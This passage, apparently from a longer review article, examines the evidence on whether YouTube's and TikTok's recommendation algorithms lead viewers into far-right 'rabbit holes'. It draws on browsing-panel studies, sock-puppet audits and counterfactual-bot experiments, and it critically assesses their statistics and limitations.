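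The researchers also compared people's viewing before and after their first session with at least four far-right videos. These people went on to watch about 31 seconds more far-right video per day (give or take 20 seconds) than a group with similar demographics, politics and earlier browsing who never watched more than one in a session. The researchers warned against attributing the difference to the videos, because a person who watches four in one session was probably already interested.

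### How viewers reached far-right videos

Nielsen logged which pages people opened, but not what YouTube recommended on those pages. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore looked for viewing patterns that would appear if the recommender strongly influenced what people watched. For example, they looked at how viewers reached each video, which they inferred from the page opened just before it.

| Page opened just before the video | Far right | Anti-woke | Center | Left |
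|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 38.6% | 32.0% | 40.1% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Outside website | 41.3% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| Search | 6.4% | 7.5% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Channel page or other YouTube page | 8.7% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 5.1% |

Outside websites were the largest source of views of far-right videos. When people opened a right-wing or far-right video straight after visiting a news site, about half the time that site was itself right-wing or far-right, such as Fox News, Breitbart or InfoWars. The researchers stressed that viewers were about twice as likely to reach a far-right video from somewhere other than a YouTube video. But those other sources included the YouTube homepage, which consists largely of recommendations. Counting the homepage, up to 44% of far-right views could have come from a recommendation, compared with 41% for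 the center and 51% for the left. Far-right videos didn't depend on recommendations more than other political videos did, but the recommender may still have supplied a large part of their views.

Even the 44% could be too high or too low. People can go from one video to another without following a recommendation, which would inflate the figure. It would be too low if someone had several tabs open, because a video that YouTube suggested in one tab could look as if it came from a news site open in another.

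The table also counts views rather than people. If a recommendation introduces a man to a channel, and he then follows a link to it from his favourite far-right website every day for two years, the table records one arrival from a recommendation and about 700 from outside YouTube. The rabbit-hole claim is about that first view, but frequent viewers' later visits far outnumber such views in the total.

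The second pattern was the order of videos within a session, which the researchers defined as a run of YouTube pages without a long break (an hour after a video, or ten minutes after any other YouTube page). If recommendations lead people to more extreme videos, far-right videos should cluster near the end. The researchers gave each video in a session a position between 0 and 1:

$$\text{position} = \frac{i - 1}{M - 1}$$

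where *i* is the video's place in the order and *M* is the number of videos in the session. The sixteenth video of 21, for example, has position 15/20, or 0.75. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. They also made up a smaller share of long sessions than of short ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which an evening on YouTube typically ends with more extreme videos than it began with. It is weaker evidence against the claim that recommendations lead a minority of viewers to such videos. Suppose long sessions contain 1,000 far-right views, of which 950 come from fans who watch equally often in both halves of a session and 50 come from people led to the videos by recommendations in the second half. The second half would contain 525 views, which is hard to tell from an even split.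 The test also can't detect a change that takes months. Four fifths of all sessions consisted of a single video, so someone like Caleb Cain could have moved toward more extreme videos from one visit to the next.

Hosseinmardi 2021 also compared viewing on YouTube with reading elsewhere. Members of the far-right community were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites, and anti-woke viewers were about twice as likely. This suggests that many of them liked such material both on and off YouTube. But it doesn't show whether the viewing or the reading came first, and a person who discovers Breitbart through a YouTube host would produce the same pattern.

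Deleted videos are a problem for both comparisons. About a fifth of the videos had disappeared by the time the researchers looked up their channels, including everything from InfoWars, whose channel YouTube had terminated. The researchers trained a model to guess the missing labels, partly from the other videos in the session and the news sites the person visited. The model would be less likely to give a deleted far-right video a far-right label if someone reached it after an hour of mainstream news than if it appeared in a fan's session. This could hide some of the cases the session test was meant to find and exaggerate the match between YouTube viewing and other browsing. The researchers accepted only high-confidence labels, so their totals for each category are minimums.

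### An extension that also recorded recommendations

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), a different team from the YouTube engineers led by another Chen, filled the main gap in Nielsen's logs in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They surveyed 4,000 Americans, 1,181 of whom agreed to install a browser extension between July 21 and December 31, 2020. Whenever a participant opened a video, the extension saved a copy of the page, including the recommendations beside the video (usually 20). The copy also showed whether the participant subscribed to the channel, because YouTube's button reads "Subscribed" for subscribers. The participants opened about 1.1 million videos in total, and half of the participants stayed in the study for at least 133 days.

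The researchers included extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed strong racial or gender resentment in a 2018 survey, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population. The weighting didn't fully work. Republicans still made up only 20% of the weighted group with the extension, compared with 31% of everyone surveyed. If Republicans are more likely to watch these channels, the results understate the audience.

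The researchers sorted channels by combining lists from earlier studies, including Ribeiro's and Ledwich and Zaitsev's, with lists from groups that track extremism. "Alternative" channels include Joe Rogan, Steven Crowder and Laura Loomer. "Extremist" channels include David Duke and Stefan Molyneux. Ribeiro's team had put Molyneux in a milder category, Alt-lite. During the study, 15.4% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6.1% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Alternative channels received 3.0% of all views, almost as many as mainstream media (3.6%), and extremist channels received 0.5%.

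YouTube rarely recommended alternative or extremist videos beside mainstream news or non-political videos. But Chen and colleagues found that 54% of the recommendations beside extremist videos were for alternative or extremist videos. When participants followed a recommendation from an extremist video, they chose one of these videos 74% of the time. That is more often than if they had clicked at random, like the simulated user in Ribeiro's map.

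### Four conditions for a rabbit hole

Earlier writers had used "rabbit hole" loosely. Chen and colleagues defined it by four conditions and counted how many views still qualified as they added each one:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The recommendation leads to a more extreme category than the current video | 0.07% | 5.4% |
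| The participant doesn't subscribe to the recommended channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The participant doesn't subscribe to any channel in that category | 0.01% | 3.0% |

For extremist channels alone, the final figures are 0.002% of visits and 1.0% of participants. Without the weighting, 1.0% would be about 12 people.

The conditions reduce the share of visits to about a seventeenth of its starting value, but the share of participants only to about two fifths, because subscribers make many of the visits that are removed. The 0.01% figure is a good estimate of how much of YouTube's traffic consists of rabbit holes, but the 3.0% figure is more relevant to how many people ever enter one.

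The definition is lenient in one way, since a single click is enough. Someone who subscribes to no alternative channel and goes from a cooking video to a recommended Joe Rogan interview meets all four conditions. This makes the 1.0% for extremist channels more informative than the 3.0%. The definition is strict in other ways. A recommendation that takes a viewer from Rogan to Loomer doesn't count, because both are in the alternative category. Someone who follows a recommendation to an alternative channel, subscribes and then follows recommendations to ten more such channels counts only for the first step. The definition also leaves out homepage recommendations, because the extension captured only those beside videos.

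The low totals can also hide how newcomers arrive. The 1.0% of participants who reached an extremist video through a rabbit hole are among the 6.1% who watched any, so about one in six viewers of such videos reached at least one that way. About half of that 6.1% subscribed to an extremist channel. Of those who didn't, up to a third arrived through a rabbit hole at least once. These fractions come from very few people and could easily be off by half. Still, they suggest that recommendations may have led to a substantial share of first encounters, even though they drove little of the total viewing. That fits poorly with the summary in the study's press release, Newswise's *Subscriptions fuel extreme YouTube video views*, that recommendations don't drive exposure to these channels.

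Most of those encounters did not lead to sustained viewing during the study. Participants who watched an extremist video without subscribing to any extremist channel spent an average of 0.04 minutes a week on these videos, or less than a minute over 133 days.

As an illustration, suppose that 250 million Americans use YouTube and that the participants were typical of them. Then 3.0% would be 7.5 million people who followed at least one rabbit-hole recommendation in about five months, and 1.0% would be 2.5 million who reached an extremist channel that way. Sampling error alone is large. For a simple random sample of *n* people, a 95% range around a proportion *p* is approximately

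$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,181, this gives 0.4% to 1.6%, or between 1.1 and 3.9 million people. Weighting makes the real range wider. None of these numbers is an estimate of radicalization, because most of the people counted would have watched for only seconds. The study couldn't measure how many of them came back, subscribed and changed their minds.

### A small and committed audience

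A small number of people did most of the viewing of extremist channels. Chen and colleagues found that 0.6% of participants, the equivalent of seven people, accounted for 80% of the time participants spent on these channels (the 95% range is 0.0% to 4.6%). For alternative channels, 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time. Mainstream news viewing was also concentrated, with 3.8% of participants accounting for 80% of views. The heaviest viewers of extremist videos also watched a lot of other videos. They typically spent 16 hours a week on YouTube, while the median participant spent about 12 minutes.

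Subscriptions explain much of the pattern. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of such channels, and the figure for alternative channels was 93%. For mainstream media channels, it was only 62%. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, such as a search engine or a social network. Visits to Gab, 4chan and similar sites preceded 9.3% of the views of extremist videos, a large share for such small sites.

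Non-subscribers accounted for only 15% of views of extremist videos, but they received 55% of the recommendations to those videos and accounted for about half of the times a recommendation was followed. Some of them may have subscribed to alternative channels. They were also a far larger group than the subscribers, so each of them saw few such recommendations. Still, the recommender evidently had more influence on what non-subscribers watched than on what subscribers watched.

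Chen and colleagues could also compare viewing with attitudes, because many of the participants had answered questions about race and gender in late 2018. The strongest predictor was hostile sexism, which the survey measured with items such as whether women who lose fairly to men typically complain of discrimination. Scores run from 1 to 5. In the statistical model, each extra point multiplied the expected time on extremist channels by

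$$e^{1.6} \approx 5$$

Going from the lowest score to the highest takes four such steps and raises predicted viewing from 0.08 to 51 minutes a week. The upper figure is very uncertain, ranging from 7 minutes to almost six hours. On its own, racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not once the model included hostile sexism. The two scores were so highly correlated (0.84) that 851 people are too few to separate them with much confidence.

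Feelings toward Jews didn't predict viewing, which is surprising for an audience of channels such as David Duke's.

### Whether earlier recommendations recruited the subscribers

By 2020, the typical viewer of an extremist channel was a subscriber with hostile views, but recommendations may have first exposed such viewers to these channels earlier. Caleb Cain would have fit the same description in 2016, two years after a YouTube recommendation introduced him to Molyneux. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the study leaves this possibility open.

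Chen and colleagues accept the point and take it further. Recommendations might also have made people more resentful before the 2018 survey, so the attitudes that seem to explain the viewing could partly be its result. And if the people most susceptible to these videos had already subscribed by 2020, few would have been left to fall into a new rabbit hole, and the low count could mean that the old recommendation system had been very effective.

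Racial resentment and hostile sexism were both stable between the 2018 and 2020 surveys, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.79. Attitudes this stable probably don't depend mainly on a few videos, which counts somewhat against the objection. But a stable attitude can still have an earlier cause, and the surveys began too late to detect it.

Hosseinmardi's panel covers the earlier years and allows a rough test. If recommendations had been recruiting many new viewers in 2017 and 2018, the far-right community should have grown, unless as many people were leaving. It shrank slightly, which makes mass recruitment to the far right unlikely, at least among desktop users. Recommendations may still have recruited many viewers to the anti-woke channels, which overlap heavily with the channels that Chen's team called alternative. The audience for anti-woke channels grew throughout those years, and up to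 half of their views could have come from recommendations. The drop in viewing that YouTube reported after its 2019 changes also suggests that recommendations had contributed to viewing.

The existing logs could narrow the question. Nielsen recorded the page that came before each person's first far-right video in the panel, but the published table combines first views with all later ones. Even a table of first views would miss anyone who had started before joining the panel, and it couldn't show what those people would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else. (Some of the same researchers later used bots to approximate that comparison.)

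Both studies also leave out what people watched on phones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reported that about 40% of people in a mobile panel visited YouTube in a given month, twice the share in the desktop panel, but they had no record of which videos those people watched in the app. Chen and colleagues covered only people who used Chrome or Firefox on a computer, and they call their count of rabbit holes a lower bound.

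Chen's team first published this work as a report for the Anti-Defamation League, and Representative Anna Eshoo cited it in March 2021 at a hearing where the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter testified, according to Dartmouth. Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the later paper, resists reading it as clearing YouTube. In the press release he complained that YouTube was still hosting these videos for free and "funneling" them to subscribers. That funneling is also part of what a recommender does, even if it doesn't lead viewers down a rabbit hole.

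## Trained sock puppets: Haroon 2023 and later audits

YouTube's recommendations to people in a browsing panel already reflect years of their viewing. With sock puppets, researchers can choose the viewing history. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), a team at the University of California, Davis gave more than 100,000 puppets viewing histories that reflected a political taste and recorded what YouTube then recommended. The team submitted the paper in August 2022, so the recommendations date from before then.

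### Training the puppets

Haroon and colleagues first needed a political score for each video, which they took from its audience on Twitter. They found tweets that mentioned the video and checked which well-known partisan figures the authors of those tweets followed. If *L* is the number of left-wing figures they followed and *R* the number of right-wing ones, then

$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L}$$

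For example, 18 right-wing figures and 2 left-wing ones give a score of 16/20, or +0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1. The team called videos "very right" at +0.6 or above and "very left" below −0.6, with left, center and right in between.

The score measures how one-sided a video's audience is, not how extreme the video is. A routine speech by a Republican senator scores +1 if everyone who tweets it follows only right-wing figures, while a conspiracy film that appeals to both sides scores close to 0.

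Each puppet watched 100 randomly chosen videos from one of the five categories, for 30 seconds each. The videos came from politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists. The puppets weren't signed in, because YouTube asks for phone verification, but they kept their cookies, which let the site recognize a returning browser and personalize its recommendations. This largely answers Narayanan's objection to audits that used browsers without a history. But the history is still thin, at 50 minutes of video compared with the 12,000 videos in Caleb Cain's log.

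The team then recorded each puppet's homepage. They also opened a randomly chosen training video and had the puppet follow the up-next recommendations for 20 steps, much as autoplay does.

### Homepages and trails

The homepage recommendations closely matched the training. The first recommendation was a very-right video 65.5% of the time for very-right puppets, and a very-left video 58.0% of the time for very-left puppets. The puppets differed only in what they had watched, so their viewing history must have caused the difference. This is cleaner causal evidence than any panel can provide, but recommending conservative videos to a conservative isn't yet a rabbit hole.

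The trails test that, and their results are mixed. The mean slant of very-right videos on the very-right puppets' trails went from +0.77 to +0.79, and that of very-left videos on the very-left puppets' trails went from −0.75 to −0.79. The team considered these changes statistically significant but too small to matter.

This is weaker evidence against rabbit holes than it seems, because each average includes only videos from the puppet's own category. Every video in the very-right average scores between +0.6 and +1, so the average could not have changed much. The average also doesn't measure how many such videos were recommended, so it could have stayed the same even if very-right videos had grown from a tenth of a puppet's recommendations to nine tenths.

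Haroon and colleagues measured that share separately. For very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos rose to 1.7 times its starting level after one step and had fallen to about 1.4 times by step 20. They describe this as an increase deeper in the trail, but the whole increase came at the first step. That looks more like recommendations that match a viewer's taste immediately than ones that gradually become more extreme. There was no lasting increase for very-left puppets.

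The team also counted recommendations for 4,150 "problematic" channels from the lists of earlier studies, including Ribeiro's and Ledwich and Zaitsev's. The training had used none of these channels. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined somewhat. The decline may not be real, since the earlier studies had labeled 38% of the channels at the first step but only 22% of those at the last. On the other hand, the "problematic" label covers not only white nationalists and QAnon but also socialists, religious conservatives and the whole Intellectual Dark Web, so a Joe Rogan interview counts as much as a QAnon video.

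### From 1% of recommendations to 36% of puppets

Although problematic channels never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, 36.1% of the puppets encountered at least one on their trails. The share was 40% for very-right puppets and 32% for left and center ones.

A small rate per recommendation can easily become a large share of users. If each recommendation has the same probability *p* of being problematic, independently of the others, then the chance of meeting at least one among *n* recommendations is

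$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a rate of 2%, this gives 33% after 20 recommendations and 87% after 100. The first figure looks like a good match for Haroon's 36.1%, but that is a coincidence, because the puppets received far more than 20 recommendations each. The paper's totals make a proper check possible:

| Puppets | Recommendations | For problematic channels | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 1,650,151 | 17,374 | 1.05% |
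| Left | 1,634,174 | 15,132 | 0.93% |
| Center | 1,598,058 | 16,101 | 1.01% |
| Right | 1,560,922 | 19,239 | 1.23% |
| Very right | 1,535,263 | 22,146 | 1.44% |

That is about 80 recommendations per puppet, of which 1.1% were problematic. (This is lower than any of the step-by-step percentages above, so the team probably used a different denominator for those.) With these numbers, the formula predicts that 60% of puppets would encounter a problematic channel, far more than the 36.1% that did.

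The formula fails because the recommendations aren't independent. YouTube suggests videos similar to the one that is playing, so a puppet that reaches one conspiracy video will probably get another. Puppets that got any problematic recommendations got about 2.5 on average. Their training and first video also made some puppets more likely than others to get one. Suppose half the puppets had no chance of getting one and the other half got them at twice the average rate. YouTube would make as many problematic recommendations, but they would reach only 42% of puppets. The paper has direct evidence of such clustering. The share of puppets reached stopped rising at around the tenth step, although problematic recommendations were still more common than at the beginning. Most of the later ones must therefore have gone to puppets that had already gotten one.

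Wrongly assuming independence can also make chance differences look certain. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested whether TikTok hides one side's political videos, using hourly view counts from 67 accounts between April 3 and 28, 2026. They found a gap with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ when they treated all 556,946 hourly readings as separate observations, but the gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead. Haroon's eight million recommendations also carry far less information than eight million independent observations would, which is a reason to focus more on the size of a change than on its statistical significance.

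The 36.1% also comes from a brief experiment, while a real viewer starts new trails every day. Even if only one recommendation in 1,000 were problematic, and each were independent of the others, someone who saw 100 a day would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one problematic recommendation within a month. The share of users who "encounter" extreme videos therefore means little unless the time period is given.

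Haroon and colleagues put both numbers into one sentence of their abstract. A journalist could have used it to report that at least 97% of YouTube's recommendations are harmless, or that YouTube recommends problematic channels to more than a third of users. The first story would leave out how many viewers the other recommendations reach. The second would present sock puppets as people, and most readers would picture channels worse than Joe Rogan's. The footnotes of ISD's *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), an audit by a think tank that studies extremism, list two early reactions to the study. UC Davis's news page led with more extremist recommendations for right-leaning users, and Tech Policy Press led with right-wing bias.

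### Real users who followed a rule

Megan Brown had complained that critics of recommenders leave out the question "compared to what". In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues 2026, *Political Communication*), she and her colleagues at New York University had real people act like sock puppets for one session. They recruited 1,639 American YouTube users in fall 2020. The participants logged into their own accounts, and a browser plug-in recorded what YouTube recommended. Each began with a randomly assigned video. Some then clicked on whatever interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation.

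This gives the researchers real viewing histories without real choices, which neither a panel nor a puppet can provide. They used it to separate several patterns that the public debate tends to run together:

| Pattern | What would count as evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Echo chamber | Recommendations differ with the user's own politics | Mild, and only when users chose freely |
| Content rabbit hole | Recommendations match the politics of the current video | Strong in both groups |
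| Radicalization pathway | Recommendations become narrower and more extreme with each step | Not found on average |
| Overall bias | Everyone's recommendations move in the same direction | Toward moderately conservative videos |

A viewer who gets one knitting video after another is in a content rabbit hole, even though the videos aren't extreme. This kind of repetition can be harmful if the subject is. In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes" about sadness, self-harm and body image, as Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. That complaint is about repetition, which most of the YouTube studies didn't test for.

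The finding on echo chambers changed between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, which has the same title, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) wrote that the algorithm "does, in fact, push real users into mild ideological echo chambers". All 527 people in that version followed fixed rules. In the published version, the difference between Republicans and others disappeared among people who followed fixed rules, and the team now attributes the echo chambers mainly to users' choices. The original difference was very small, so it's not surprising that it disappeared. The task always started from an assigned video, so it didn't test the homepage, where Haroon's team found the strongest personalization.

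An average can also hide a few people with extreme results. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, the team's own summary of the 2022 version, reports that 14 of the 527 participants, about 3%, ended in a rabbit hole. Their recommendations had to be more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all those in the study, and unusually uniform. Because this threshold is relative, the count might have stayed at 14 even if YouTube had made everyone's recommendations more extreme. The 3% therefore doesn't measure how many people reached white nationalist videos, and isn't comparable with the 3.0% that Chen's team found in the same autumn.

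Overall bias is harder to measure. Haroon's team also saw a tilt to the right. Their center puppets got a right or very-right video as the first homepage recommendation 44% of the time, and a center video 30% of the time. But in 2023 a team at NYU Abu Dhabi reported a left-leaning skew on YouTube. Where the center falls depends on how videos are scored. Haroon's team used Twitter audiences, while Brown's used a model trained on videos shared in Reddit's political forums. Brown's team also couldn't tell whether the algorithm favored conservative videos or YouTube had more of them.

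### Audits published in 2026

The same Abu Dhabi group then audited TikTok, where the "For You" feed chooses almost everything a user sees. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks, from late April to early November 2024. Accounts the team trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and most of that content attacked Democrats. Differences in likes, comments and other engagement didn't explain the gap.

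The training material might explain part of the apparent Republican lean. In a blog post, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team noted that the Republican channels it used for training more often belonged to independent creators, and the Democratic ones more often to officeholders. A feed that favours the style of independent creators would then look Republican without favouring a party.

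A later audit found a skew in the other direction. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 64 accounts in September 2025 and four more in January 2026. The last four liked left- and right-leaning political videos equally, but TikTok showed them mostly left-leaning ones. Four accounts is a very small sample, and the researchers suspect that the news at the time affected the result.

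Their comparison of topics is more useful. They trained groups of eight accounts, each group on a single subject. For 15 days the accounts scrolled, watching and liking videos on that subject and any cooking videos that came up. The American politics accounts saw 5,117 political videos. The flat earth accounts saw 735 videos on their subject, the vaccine accounts 126, and the climate change accounts only six, as cooking took over their feeds. Hashtags about vaccines were roughly as popular as those about politics, so popularity alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Pecher and colleagues took it as a sign that TikTok suppresses subjects prone to misinformation. Researchers could therefore have concluded that TikTok leads people toward contentious topics or away from them, depending on whether they had tested only politics or only vaccines.

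On YouTube, ISD set up three accounts posing as men aged 29 or 30 who liked cryptocurrency, Minecraft or stand-up comedy, and recorded their homepages for two weeks (it gives no dates). Between 3% and 8% of the recommendations were about news and politics, from a mix of viewpoints, and ISD found no rabbit holes. But the accounts never clicked on a recommendation during those two weeks, so YouTube had no new interest to reinforce. Three accounts are also too few to find anything uncommon. Even if half of all such accounts eventually got extremist recommendations, there would be a one in eight chance that none of the three did.

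Two other audits examine what YouTube recommends to viewers with no political history on the site. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent untrained browsers to the French "News" section between January 17 and April 10, 2022, during the presidential campaign. Among recommended videos by political figures, 444,116 came from the far left, 150,927 from the far right and 643 from the center. The imbalance appeared at the first step and grew only slightly afterward. The team didn't control for how many videos each side had made, and it counted Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a leading candidate with a large YouTube following, as far left. Recommending a leading candidate's videos in a news section during an election is very different from recommending the Holocaust denial videos Tufekci described.

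Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations*, had 100 puppets read articles on other websites. Afterward, YouTube's recommendations were very slightly more similar to claims that fact-checkers had rated false (by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1). This didn't happen in a browser that blocks Google's trackers. The results are preliminary and reported without collection dates. If they hold up, though, they complicate the panel studies, because some of what YouTube recommended to Hosseinmardi's far-right viewers may have been a response to the far-right news sites they also read.

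None of these three audits repeats Haroon's recommendation trails on today's YouTube. ISD's accounts didn't follow recommendations, Figeac's data are from 2022, and Chouaki's team looked only at homepages.

A negative result can also mean the training failed. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that only watched partisan videos didn't get noticeably partisan feeds. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand argue more generally in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* that valid conclusions about a recommender depend on many design decisions like how accounts are trained.

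### Puppets that always say yes

Haroon's puppets played whatever YouTube put next, but people ignore most recommendations. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their results show what would happen if users followed the recommendations. Real users may seldom follow recommendations for extreme videos. Chen and colleagues found that people who didn't subscribe to alternative or extremist channels rarely saw or followed recommendations for them. Suppose that people click on one in 100 of the problematic recommendations they see. If 36.1% of users see 2.5 each, about 0.9% of users will click on one.

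The defence is that the method depends on the puppets' obedience. When two puppets differ only in their history, any systematic difference in their recommendations comes from YouTube. The method can therefore show what the system offers a 20-year-old who has watched an hour of Fox News, whether or not the 20-year-old clicks. For this purpose, Haroon's homepage results are hard to fault, apart from the thin histories.

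The defence works less well for the trails, because each click changes what YouTube offers next, so the clicking rule affects the result. Blind clicking can understate the danger, although people usually assume it exaggerates it. In Brown and colleagues' experiment it hid an echo chamber effect, since Republicans got more conservative recommendations than others only when they could choose. The participants in Chen's panel who followed recommendations from extremist videos also picked alternative and extremist ones more often than random clicking would have. A puppet that always plays the next video probably overstates the risk for a viewer with no interest in white nationalism, and may understate it for someone who is already curious. Some of Hosseinmardi's team later built bots that copied the histories of real people, to deal with both kinds of viewer.

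## Counterfactual bots and the amplification paradox

Haroon's team gave its puppets invented viewing histories, while the panel studies recorded real ones. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods. They had bots replay real people's viewing histories, then let most of the bots follow recommendations while one kept replaying the history. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The researchers concluded that recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role".

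### Four copies of one viewer

The histories came from a newer Nielsen panel of 87,988 Americans, whose desktop browsing the company recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. The researchers took the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 videos and sampled 24,871 histories from them, each 120 videos long. They classified each history by the politics of the news in its first 60 videos. Only 144 histories, from 90 people, were heavy in far-right videos.

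For each history in the experiment, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, the bots followed different rules:

- The control bot continued the real person's history.
- The "up next" bot always played the first video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked any of the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
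- The "random homepage" bot picked any of the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The estimate is a subtraction:

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{algorithm}}$$

where *y* is the partisan score of the videos a bot watched. If the difference is positive, the person chose more right-wing videos than the recommendations would have supplied, and the recommender counts as moderating. If it is negative, the recommender counts as pushing the person to the right.

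The scores are for whole channels rather than single videos. They come from *Tube2Vec*, in which Boesinger, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to find similar channels from data such as who shares their videos on Reddit. The average score is zero and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.08. Hosseinmardi and colleagues called a channel far right if it scored above 0.16, which is two standard deviations above the average. This category is defined by partisanship, so it isn't comparable with Ribeiro's Alt-right list.

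The experiment used 125 histories, of which 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 were far-right to varying degrees (35 low, 41 medium and 17 high). In the panel, about two thirds of histories were centrist and about 1% were far-right, so a random sample of 125 would have included only one or two far-right viewers, the group the debate is about. The paper calls the 125 histories "focal users", but the 93 far-right ones came from at most 90 people, so some histories must come from the same person.

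### What the bots watched

All three kinds of recommendation led to less partisan viewing than the real person's own history. The gap was small for centrists and widened as the person's history became more far-right. The researchers quantified this with a regression that predicts the gap from the step in the path and the number of center, right and far-right videos in the first 60.

| Rule | Constant | Constant divided by 0.08 | Added to the gap by each far-right video in the first 60 |
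|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 | 0.002 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite the positive regression constants as confirmation that recommendations moderate viewing. But each constant is the predicted gap when all the other variables are zero. As the paper writes the formula, that describes someone who had watched no center, right or far-right videos. The experiment included nobody like that, so the constants are not average effects.

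The last column is more informative. For a viewer with 30 far-right and 10 center videos in the first 60, the up-next model predicts a gap of about 0.11 (each center video subtracts 0.001), which is more than a standard deviation. For a viewer with 60 center videos, it predicts about −0.03, which would put the recommendations slightly to the right of the person's own choices. The second figure could easily be zero, because rounding the coefficients to three decimals can shift it by 0.03 in either direction. In the preprint, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) described the differences for centrists as small, with effect sizes below 0.2. So the evidence for moderation comes almost entirely from people who were already watching many far-right videos.

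The researchers also found no sign that the gap changed as the bots went deeper. The coefficient for depth is 0.000 under all three rules, but any coefficient below 0.0005 would round to 0.000. Over 60 videos, 0.0005 per step would add up to 0.03, as much as the up-next constant, so the result rules out a steep change but not a slow one. The preprint's table marked the depth coefficient for the up-next rule as highly significant, while the published table marks none of the three as significant.

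Another weakness of the score is that left and right cancel out. A bot that watched 30 far-left videos at −0.2 and 30 far-right videos at +0.2 would average zero, the same as a bot that watched 60 baking videos. This is unlikely to explain the findings, because the team got similar results with a score for how strongly channels present themselves as anti-establishment, which should stay high for a bot that moves between the two extremes. The results were also similar for people who mostly watched far-left videos, and when the bots of the 17 heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to those viewers' three most visited channels.

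The 2021 panel study found that people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more of them, but it was unclear from the logs whether the person or the recommender was responsible. The bots help answer this question. People's later viewing was more partisan than what YouTube offered to bots with the same recent history, and this gap grew with the number of far-right videos among the last six that the bots had replayed. A burst of far-right viewing therefore seems to reflect a change in what the person is looking for more than an overreaction by the recommender.

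In a second experiment, the team measured how quickly YouTube stops recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Bots replayed 30 videos from a far-right viewing history, then switched to a centrist's history. After roughly 30 centrist videos, the sidebar looked like that of a viewer who had never watched far-right videos. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar changed just as quickly and the homepage more slowly. Homa Hosseinmardi explained that the sidebar depends more on the current video and the homepage more on the viewer's tastes, Reissman and Gardiner reported in the University of Pennsylvania's release.

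A heavy viewer might watch thirty videos in a weekend, but an average member of the 2021 panel would need well over a year. The bots also switched because the researchers programmed them to, whereas a person trying to leave the far right might still click on one of the far-right videos that remain on the homepage. The experiment doesn't show what the recommender would do then.

### What counts as preference

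The release was headlined *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*. The experiment can't show this directly, because the bots have no beliefs. It compares what people watched with what the recommender would have supplied from the same point on. In the release, Hosseinmardi said that the gap "corresponds to an intrinsic preference of users" for partisan videos, relative to what the algorithm recommends. But that preference may not be intrinsic, because earlier recommendations may have helped form it before the replay began, as with the subscribers in Chen's panel.

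Suppose that a man would watch videos with an average score of 0.04 if YouTube had never recommended anything to him. Over several years, recommendations introduce him to channels that he comes to like, and his average rises to 0.20. The researchers then have bots replay 60 of his videos, and the bot that follows recommendations ends up at 0.12. Their estimate is

$$0.20 - 0.12 = (0.04 + 0.16) - 0.12 = +0.08$$

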